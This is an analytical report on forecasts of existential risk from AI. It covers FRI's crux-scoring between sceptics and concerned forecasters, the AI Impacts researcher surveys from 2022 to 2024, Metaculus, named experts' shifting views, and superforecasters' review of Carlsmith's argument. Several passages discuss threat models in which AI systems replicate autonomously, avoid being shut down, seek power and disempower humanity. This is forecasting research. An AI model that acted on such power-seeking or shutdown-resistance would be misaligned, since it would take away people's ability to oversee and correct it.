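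FRI's first score measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Write H for existential catastrophe by 2100 and C for the event in the crux. The score is:

expected change = P(C) × D(P(H | C), P(H)) + P(not C) × D(P(H | not C), P(H))

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q. FRI used a logarithmic scale because it thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

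The crux that did best at bringing the two sides together was whether an independent evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI models can replicate autonomously. Yael, a concerned participant, gave existential catastrophe a 22.9% chance and this finding a 31.5% chance. The finding would raise Yael's estimate of catastrophe to 30.5%, and its absence would lower the estimate to 19.4%. Using base-10 logarithms, the crux scores about 0.0032 for Yael. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.234, so the crux achieves about 1.35% of the maximum score.

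Blake, a sceptic, initially put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.20% and gave the finding a 15% chance. Blake would raise the risk estimate to 0.22% if the finding occurred and lower it to 0.196% if it didn't. Learning whether it occurred would therefore be only about 0.01% as informative to Blake as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

A second score measures whether the answer would bring two people closer together. It measures their disagreement by adding D(p, q) and D(q, p), which simplifies to:

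disagreement = (p − q) × log(ratio of odds)

This multiplies the gap in probability by the logarithm of the odds ratio, so it combines two of the measures used earlier to judge whether a gap has narrowed. FRI calculates the disagreement for each of the two possible answers, then averages the results, weighted by a compromise between the pair's probabilities for the event. For Blake and Yael, the compromise is about 22%.

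Blake and Yael start 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive answer to the crux would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, and a negative answer would narrow it to about 19.2. The weighted average is about 21.7, so the crux closes about one point of the gap on average. On FRI's logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to 1.2 points.

Even this small narrowing depends on using the compromise probability. With Yael's own 31.5% as the weight, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can expect their own estimate to fall on average. The compromise makes the finding less likely than Yael thinks, so Yael's estimate is more likely to fall and the expected gap shrinks. Blake's estimate hardly moves in either case.

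FRI paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, for 121 pairs in all. The replication question, in its ten-minute or its one-hour version, reduced disagreement the most in 49 pairs. The next best question did so in only seven. FRI concluded that different expectations about the years to 2030 explain little of the dispute, at least on the questions it tried. It did not ask how people would respond if several surprising events all happened, and these could have a larger effect together.

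### A finding that models can replicate

The full question was whether ARC Evals, an independent evaluator now called METR, or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that the most advanced AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. Tests that closely simulate real-world conditions would count. If evaluators disagreed, a panel of experts would try to determine what most of them believed.

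The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Sceptics said such a finding would raise their median risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. An appendix to the report puts the raised estimate at 0.25%, which matches the median from the ten-minute version of the question, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

A tenfold rise, from 0.1% to 1%, is well within the limit on updating. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and the chance of the finding at 1% could raise their risk estimate to as much as 10% (0.1% divided by 1%) if the finding came. Under Carlsmith's rule, they should give at most a 10% chance to their estimate ever reaching 1%, and the sceptics gave only a 1% chance to the finding that would raise it that far.

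By the same numbers, the sceptics would learn little if no evaluator reported these abilities by 2030. For them, the chance of both the finding and the catastrophe is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which is a tenth of their total risk of 0.1%. The other nine tenths comes from futures without such a finding, so its absence should lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. The concerned group's median would fall to about 23%.

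This calculation treats the group medians as if they belonged to one person. Some sceptics would react much more strongly to the finding. Gus put the risk at 0.5% and the chance of the finding at 3.5%, but would raise the risk estimate to 5% if the finding occurred. Kim, who gave the finding only a 0.1% chance, would also move to 5%, from 0.02%.

The concerned group disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Five members would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points. Others thought it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time, or that it would prompt governments to act. Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that people would be unlikely to test such a powerful system openly, and that a system that revealed these abilities was probably on humanity's side. The finding would leave the group's median estimate unchanged at 25%.

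Sceptics might not react as they predicted, either. Someone who imagined an alarming demonstration in 2023 might be unmoved by a model that met the criteria only narrowly or technically. James noted that a model could only just meet them, and Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically done so. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong argued that one version of the criteria was much harder to meet than the rest, because the most advanced models run on specialised hardware.

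### What else would change their minds

The other cruxes are relevant to how language models should have changed the sceptics' estimates. The table gives group medians for some of them. "Risk" is the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes bug-free code of over 10,000 lines | 70% | 0.12% | 65% | 25% |
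| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 0.20% | 33% | 26% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |

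In 2023 the sceptics already expected AI to become good at programming, and they gave it twice the probability that the concerned group did of solving a famous mathematical problem. They said neither achievement would raise their risk estimate above 0.12%. If they predicted their own reactions correctly, better language models alone should have had little effect on that estimate. A large rise would need something else, such as evidence of AI causing harm or other superforecasters changing their minds.

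Among the questions closing by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, those people were alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The median sceptic would not react at all if those researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. They doubt that following the crowd is the main reason participants would respond.

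The concerned participants often drew opposite conclusions from the same event. FRI asked about "transformative" economic growth by 2070, meaning a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. The median probability was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the sceptics, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. But the concerned group split six to five on whether such growth would lower or raise the risk. Vincent thought it would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and would then put the risk at 60%, while Stella thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, and would put the risk at 1%.

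There are good reasons to doubt these conditional forecasts. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if AI caused two escalating disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour's work on the same question. They also expected new AI policies to change their estimates only slightly, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of the political response to AI. The sceptics said they would change their estimates in response to real demonstrations, but they might change them more or less than they expect.

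### Agreement about the longer run

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes, and the two groups agreed more on these than on the main question. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics' median probability that such AI would exist by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned group.

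FRI also asked about three very bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The median chance of at least one of these within 1,000 years was 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, so the two groups disagreed mainly about timing.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
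| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

(The sceptics' three figures add up to more than 30% because medians of separate answers need not add up.)

Rosenberg and colleagues call this substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks over longer periods and with a broader set of harms. This agreement is loose, since two people can both say 35% while one means extinction and the other means widespread misery. On the chance that AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100, the worriers' median was still 12% and the sceptics' about 0.02%.

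The sceptics' timeline for powerful AI does not explain their low estimate. At the end of the study, their median risk was 0.12%, with a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. If all of the risk comes from powerful AI, then:

risk given powerful AI = 0.12% / 0.9 ≈ 0.13%

The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving, so becoming certain of it would raise their risk estimate by a factor of only about 1.11. The same calculation takes the concerned group from 20% to about 23%. To reach even 1%, the sceptics would need to decide that powerful AI was more than seven times as dangerous as they had thought.

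The exception is if the arrival date itself affects the danger. Many sceptics expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that could threaten everyone. They argued that some important tasks would still need humans, robots would improve slowly, and people might choose not to use the technology widely. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worrier expected this in 2045.

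If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2090, the rest of the process has sixty more years to happen before 2100. James said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later. As a rough illustration, a sceptic who moved their whole schedule forward by a century would add the 12% chance of a very bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 to their 7.6% for this century, making nearly 20%, without changing their mind about whether AI is dangerous in the end. Shorter timelines could therefore raise a sceptic's estimate for 2100 considerably, but only if the later stages also come sooner.

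### Different standards of evidence

FRI's last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. Besides the difference over theoretical arguments, Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would keep living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

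Rosenberg and colleagues' best evidence for a deeper difference in worldview is that neither group gave much weight to the other's opinions. If people disagree only about facts, learning that a well-informed opponent has changed their mind should usually tell them something. The concerned group would learn a little if superforecasters became more worried, but the median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers became less worried. But Rosenberg and colleagues did not test the worldview explanation directly, and they suggest that training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

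Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed the idea that the groups differ in how much they trust long theoretical arguments. One said that calling this a general difference in worldview requires knowing whether the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it likes.

Another commenter thought the difference might come from the positions the two sides were defending. Nobody has ever built an AI smarter than humans, and no technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a sceptic only has to point to the historical record. Someone who expects a break with that record has to explain why, probably in several steps. If so, the same person might rely on theory when arguing for AI risk and on precedent when arguing against something else.

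The first commenter replied that this could explain the concerned group's behaviour without making its conclusions more reliable, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The commenter also saw the group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as strong evidence against its argument. FRI has said it would like to study whether the difference appears in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. The answers would help test the disposition hypothesis.

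## 2022 to 2026: repeated surveys of AI researchers and open forecasting platforms

The XPT and the 2023 debate relied on small groups of people willing to spend weeks on forecasting. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, asks thousands of AI researchers for about 15 minutes each. She ran the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. The 2022 round closed almost four months before ChatGPT's release and the 2023 round opened ten months after it, so comparing them should show how the wider field reacted.

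Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they wrote to people who had published in the past year at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. AI Impacts invited authors from the same six venues in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The figures below for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio.

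| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June to August | October | December |
| Publication venues | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| People in the analysis | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | about 17% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour by | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median risk of extinction or similar, general wording | 5% | 5% | 10% |

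The 10% response rate for 2024 is based on all 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

### The expected dates

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone chooses to use them. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and the probability of HLMI by that year. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

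That year barely changed before ChatGPT, going from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey. It then moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. The expected wait fell from 37 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

The answers depend heavily on the question format. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and their combined answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers put it 34 years away. This difference is larger than the drop from 2022 to 2023. But the format can't explain the drop, because both rounds used both formats, and even the 34 years was shorter than the 37 years from the two formats combined in 2022.

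Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, yet the 2022 respondents expected full automation 104 years after HLMI, and the difference was still 56 years in 2024. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Neither date is reliable to within a few decades, although both have moved earlier in each round since 2022.

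Researchers changed their forecasts for particular skills much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys covered 32 of the same tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. On average, the expected date moved one year earlier, though for 11 of the tasks it moved later. The year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving also changed little, from 2029 to 2027.

Grace and colleagues mention ChatGPT's launch, other AI progress, two widely signed letters about AI safety, and governments' first steps towards regulation as background to the 2023 survey. Any of these could plausibly have caused the shift, but they all happened between the same two surveys, in what AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months". A researcher who shortened her timeline because ChatGPT impressed her would look the same in the data as one who did so because her colleagues had signed a letter.

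Researchers answered the 2024 survey only three months after the first reasoning models were released, and their answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The survey therefore can't show how researchers responded to most of what those models later did.

### The risk estimates

AI Impacts asks about the risk in three ways and assigns each respondent to one at random:

1. The general wording asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species.
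2. The control wording asks for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome.
3. The century wording is the general one with a limit of 100 years.

The medians in 2022 were 5% for the general wording and 10% for the control wording. Both were the same in 2023, when the century wording also had a median of 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A separate question about "extremely bad outcomes", with human extinction as the example, had a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but none of the comparable risk medians changed.

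The general and control wordings have no deadline, so a researcher who already expected advanced AI to arrive eventually has no reason to change her answer just because she now expects it sooner.

ChatGPT and the events around it seem to have led many researchers to expect HLMI sooner, but other answers suggest that they had not changed their minds about what would follow it. In both 2022 and 2023, respondents assessed an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct in both years. The median estimate of the chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years of HLMI was 20% both times.

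The next round broke the pattern, with the median for the general wording doubling to 10% in 2024. Portfolio reports that the mean was 18.3%, compared with 16.2% in 2023. The question has no deadline, so an earlier expected date for HLMI can't explain much of the rise. If the rise is real, researchers had become either more worried about advanced AI itself or more confident that it would arrive at all.

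### Rounding

A median that goes from 5% to 10% may reflect a small change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 35% of respondents say 1% or less, 35% say 5%, and 30% say 10% or more, so the median is 5%. If half of the middle group moves up to 10%, the top group grows to 47.5%, but the median is still 5%. If another three in every hundred respondents move up, the median rises to 10%.

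Something like this could have happened between 2022 and 2024. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The share must have been below half for the general wording, since its median was 5%. In 2024, 51% gave at least 10% across the three wordings combined. If two in every hundred respondents had answered below 10% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%.

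Because of this rounding, the unchanged median from 2022 to 2023 could hide a moderate rise in worry, and the doubling from 2023 to 2024 probably exaggerates one. Comparing the median with the headline date is also slightly unfair. The date comes from averaging everyone's curve, so it shifts when any respondent's answer changes, whereas a median of round numbers can stay the same while many people change their answers.

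The mean is a better guide to small changes, and it rose by 2.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Some of that could be chance. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compares the 2023 answers with those of AI models and gives the researchers' standard deviation as 23 points, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. There were 1,321 answers to the general wording that year. If about half of the 1,489 people who answered a risk question in 2024 saw the general wording, and their answers were equally spread out, the standard error of the difference is:

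√(23²/1321 + 23²/745) ≈ 1.05 percentage points

The rise is about twice that. Sampling error alone would produce a change this large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. So there was probably some real rise among the people who replied, but it was much smaller than the rise in the medians.

Wording can also produce a difference as large as the doubling. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the control wording should get a lower answer than the general one. But in 2023 it got 10%, while the general wording got 5% from a different random part of the same sample. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, and the size of the effect shows that people's estimates are not firm. The comparison from 2023 to 2024 avoids this problem because it uses the same wording.

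Survey respondents who answer 5% may mean something far smaller. FRI found that members of the public gave drastically lower probabilities after seeing a list of unlikely events. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely to be a big issue for its survey. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% and who wants to enter a whole number would naturally type 0 or 1 rather than 5. If 5% stood for a tiny number, it would also be unclear what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. If more thought usually led to much lower estimates, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should give lower figures than everyone else, but their figures are similar or somewhat higher.

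These are good reasons to believe that the median respondent did not mean one in a million, but weaker reasons to believe that she had a definite view. Respondents who had thought only a little, or very little, about the social impact of such machines also had a median of 5%. This shows, as AI Impacts argues, that committed worriers are not driving the result. But it may also mean that people write 5% when they think something is possible and have no particular estimate in mind.

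### Who replied

Each round draws a new sample, so the mix of respondents could have changed between rounds. The clearest change was in 2023, when the survey grew from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the expansion is unlikely to have produced the 13-year drop.

Non-response bias is harder to rule out, since at least 83% of the people AI Impacts contacted in each round did not take part. AI Impacts tries to keep people's views on risk from affecting whether they respond. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only about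 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been AI safety researchers.

In 2023, women took part at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. They expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, and their median risk estimates were higher. A representative sample might therefore have been somewhat more worried than the real one, or at least not much less worried.

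Surveys without such precautions can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University. The survey used a question adapted from the general wording, and the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The question differed slightly and the survey took place more than two years after AI Impacts' 2023 round, but much of the difference from 5% probably comes from who chose to attend.

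A far milder version of this could have produced the rise in 2024. If 45% of all researchers would give a risk of at least 10%, and they became 27% more likely to reply than the rest, they would make up 51% of the sample, and the median would move from 5% to 10% without anyone changing their mind. The response rate fell by a third between the two rounds, and AI risk had become a more familiar subject by the end of 2024. A shift like this is therefore possible, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

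The share of respondents who would be most optimistic if AI development went "much slower" over the next five years also rose, from 5% to 9%, according to Portfolio. This is some evidence that worry really increased, although a change in who replied could have raised this figure too.

The 2024 sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think so because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of experts may also include too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential. A bias that stayed constant between rounds would distort the dates but not the trend. The drop in the companies' publishing is more of a problem for the trend because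 it has grown over time.

### What researchers can show about base-rate reasoners

AI researchers are a poor proxy for either side of the dispute. They are experts in building AI but, as Grace and colleagues point out, may have no particular skill at forecasting. AI Impacts does not ask whether they based their estimates on past frequencies or on an argument about how advanced AI would behave. Most have not studied AI risk closely, and when another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk.

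The series is more useful for checking one part of the claim, that seeing ChatGPT was enough to make a person without a settled view much more worried about extinction. If that were true, the effect should have appeared among these researchers in 2023. They reacted strongly to that year's events, but mainly by predicting that HLMI would arrive sooner. Any rise in their risk estimates came later or was too small to move a median.

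### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and make forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, including a Turing test and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "first general AI system" question has harder tests, such as assembling a model car from instructions.

Changes in these dates are easy to misread. For example, the crowd's median date for weakly general AI might be 20 months away, then move 16 months later over the next 11 months.

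This would look as though the crowd had become more doubtful about AI progress, but most of the change could have happened without any bad news. Imagine a forecaster who at the start thought the event was equally likely to happen in any given month, as long as it had not happened already. Her median was 20 months away, so the monthly chance h must satisfy:

(1 − h)^20 = 0.5, which gives h ≈ 3.4%

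Eleven months later the event has not happened, and she has learned nothing else. Her median is still 20 months away, so its date is now 11 months later. The passage of time therefore accounts for 11 of the 16 months, and the other five need another explanation. If she had been more confident of a particular date, her median would have moved less in that time, and more of the 16 months would need another explanation.

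The details of the tests may also affect the forecasts. An AI system might be able to pass all of them long before anyone arranges the right kind of Turing test or tests it on an old video game. Forecasters who noticed this could move their dates later while becoming more impressed by AI.

Measuring the crowd's reaction to ChatGPT would require its forecasts from before and after the release, and even those would cover only the timeline.

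The Metaculus crowd is also a poor stand-in for base-rate reasoners. Its members may work from past frequencies, follow the arguments about AI risk closely, or do both. People interested in the subject are more likely to forecast on it and to keep their forecasts up to date. The median could move because sceptics changed their minds, because worriers did, or because different people took part.

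## 2022 to 2026: what named sceptics and long-standing worriers said before and after

Surveys record that people changed their answers but seldom record why. Researchers and writers who discuss AI in public usually give reasons, so their statements can show whether a working system or an argument changed their minds. The table lists what twelve people said before and after an advance in language models. For most of them the advance is ChatGPT or GPT-4, and for François Chollet it is the first reasoning models.

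| Person | When advanced AI will come | How dangerous it will be |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2015: not before 2070. 2023: 20 years or less | 2015: doubts that people could control it. 2024: 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years |
| Yoshua Bengio | Before 2023: decades or more. 2023: 5 to 20 years | 2019: debates the arguments. 2023: calls for a pause |
| Douglas Hofstadter | 2022: GPT-3 understands nothing. 2023: perhaps a few years | 2023: AI may soon eclipse humanity |
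| Yann LeCun | 2022: language models will not get there. 2024: perhaps a decade, by another route | 2019: nothing to fear. 2024: the same |
| Gary Marcus | 2022: offers to bet against it by 2029. 2024: still betting against fast progress | 2023: worried about misuse of mediocre AI. 2025: more worried |
| François Chollet | 2024: about 10 years. 2025: about 5 years | 2017: rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion |
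| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Declines to name a date | 2022: extinction nearly certain. 2025: the same |
| Joe Carlsmith | 2021: 65% by 2070 | 2021: 5% by 2070. May 2022: over 10% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020: 2050. August 2022: 2040. 2023: 2036 | — |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Early 2022: 2029. December 2022: 2027. January 2026: 2030 | 2024: 70%. 2026: 70% |
| Eli Lifland | July 2022: 2050. January 2024: 2038. January 2026: 2035 | September 2022: 50% |
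| Matthew Barnett | — | 2023: less worried, because language models grasp human values |

The definitions of "advanced AI" and of the danger differ slightly in nearly every row, so the rows are better for seeing which way one person's view moved than for comparing two people's views.

### Three experts who became worried

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is the best-known convert, though he already accepted part of the case for danger in 2015. He told *The New Yorker* that year that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. In May 2023, as he left Google, he told *The New York Times* that he had thought such AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

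Hinton gave *MIT Technology Review* two reasons. The first was GPT-4, which seemed to know far more than any one person despite having far fewer connections than a human brain. This suggested to him that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. The second was the theoretical point that thousands of copies of a digital system can each learn something different and share it at once, which brains cannot do. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades.

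He moved his expected date by decades, but his view of what would follow seems to have changed much less. Someone who once expected uncontrollable machines in 2070 and now expects them in 2040 has good reason to sound far more alarmed, even if his estimate of what would happen once they arrive has not changed.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, had also encountered the arguments early. In October 2019 he joined a public exchange on Facebook in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off. Bengio did not begin warning the public about extinction until 2023. He says that using ChatGPT that winter made a remote problem feel close. He came to expect human-level AI in roughly 5 to 20 years, having previously expected it to take decades or longer. His earlier timeline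 is weaker evidence than Hinton's 2015 remark because it comes from his own recollection, and people who have changed their minds can misremember how far they moved.

In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, described in *The Economist* how he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered as if the questions made sense, and Hofstadter concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. Thirteen months later he told a podcast interviewer that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that machines to rival human minds were centuries away, and now feared that they might overtake people within a few years. He attributed the change to a series of systems, from chess and Go programs to machine translation and then the GPT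 models.

All three give more credit to systems they saw than to arguments they read. Hinton and Bengio may have known the argument and had no strong objection to it, but thought it was about machines they would not live to see. ChatGPT would then have led them to expect such machines sooner, so that the argument applied to their own century. This explanation fits the two of them at least as well as the idea that they distrusted abstract argument and needed a demonstration.

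### Three who stayed sceptical

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, had the same information and did not become worried. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that evolution produced the wish to dominate, and that intelligent machines would have it only if people built it in. In June 2022 he published a proposal for reaching human-level AI through systems that learn how the physical world works, because he thought predicting text would never be enough. He left Meta to build such systems.

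In October 2024 LeCun guessed that human-level AI might be a decade away, and told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of an existential threat was nonsense. He rejects both factors in the usual argument for AI risk, at least for language models. He thinks they will not become the dangerous kind of AI, and that the AI that does match people will pursue the objectives its designers give it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, became more worried without expecting advanced AI any sooner. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, and soon afterwards he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by 2029. A year later he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. He said he feared that widely used mediocre AI could spread falsehoods and help criminals, whether or not anybody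 was close to AGI. In December 2024 he was still betting against fast progress, this time over ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027. In 2025 he raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from a very low level because he thought Musk and his AI company were reckless.

François Chollet moved in the opposite direction from Marcus. In 2017 he had argued against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself ever faster, because intelligence depends on its surroundings and many bottlenecks slow improvement. He also designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test whether a system can handle problems unlike any it has seen. OpenAI's early reasoning models did far better on the puzzles than earlier language models had, and in 2025 Chollet said he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to five. He attributed the change to what the new models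 could do and did not link it to any greater fear of them.

After ChatGPT, Marcus changed his mind about how dangerous AI is, and Chollet about when advanced AI would arrive. A count of "updates after ChatGPT" would group these two different changes together. Neither man accepted the argument that advanced AI would probably take over.

### Yudkowsky and Cotra

The second part of the claim is that argument-driven forecasters held steady because they had expected this kind of progress. The closest example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and did more than anyone to develop the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In April 2022 he wrote that humanity's survival was unattainable and that people should aim to fail with dignity. In March 2023 he wrote in *Time* that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone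 on Earth would die. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case.

However, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023 that GPT-4 was somewhat smarter than any model he had thought its method would ever produce. His estimate of the danger was already so high that it had little room to rise. If a person goes from 95% to 99%, the odds rise from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1, about a fivefold increase, but a listener hears both numbers as "almost certainly". A forecaster whose estimate is already very high can therefore take in a good deal of evidence without appearing to change their mind.

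Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her estimate of when AI would transform the world on how much computing power it would take to train a system capable of doing so. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, her 2020 forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2050, and her 2022 forecast moved the date to 2040. She made that revision in August 2022, partly because she had decided that automating AI research alone might be transformative enough, which is easier than automating everything. In November 2023 she put the automation of nearly all remote jobs at 2036. Although the milestones differ, her largest recorded shift came before ChatGPT was released.

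### Superforecasters review Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith also raised his risk estimate before ChatGPT, from the 5% he published in April 2021 to more than 10% by May 2022. A group of superforecasters later led him to lower it slightly.

Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 to Good Judgment Inc., a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. The FTX Future Fund had begun the project, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. It concerns AI systems that are better than people at some important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power.

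| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters as a group, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Systems that do not seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 50% | 58% |
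| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| The six figures above it, multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Good Judgment collected the forecasts both before and after ChatGPT's release. Twenty-one superforecasters first answered on their own in September 2022. They then moved to a shared platform, where they could question one another. Other superforecasters added forecasts there. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, and took the median of everyone's final answers.

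The overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1% between the two columns, which fits the first part of the claim. But the product of the median estimates for the premises fell by about three quarters, from 0.9% in September to 0.2% in May. (The product of several medians need not equal the median of people's own products, so some mismatch is normal.) The group had become more confident that someone would be able to build these systems, but less confident that the systems would take over or that a takeover would amount to an existential catastrophe. Given these conflicting changes, along with team discussion and the addition of new members, the rise in the overall estimate is poor evidence that ChatGPT alarmed superforecasters.

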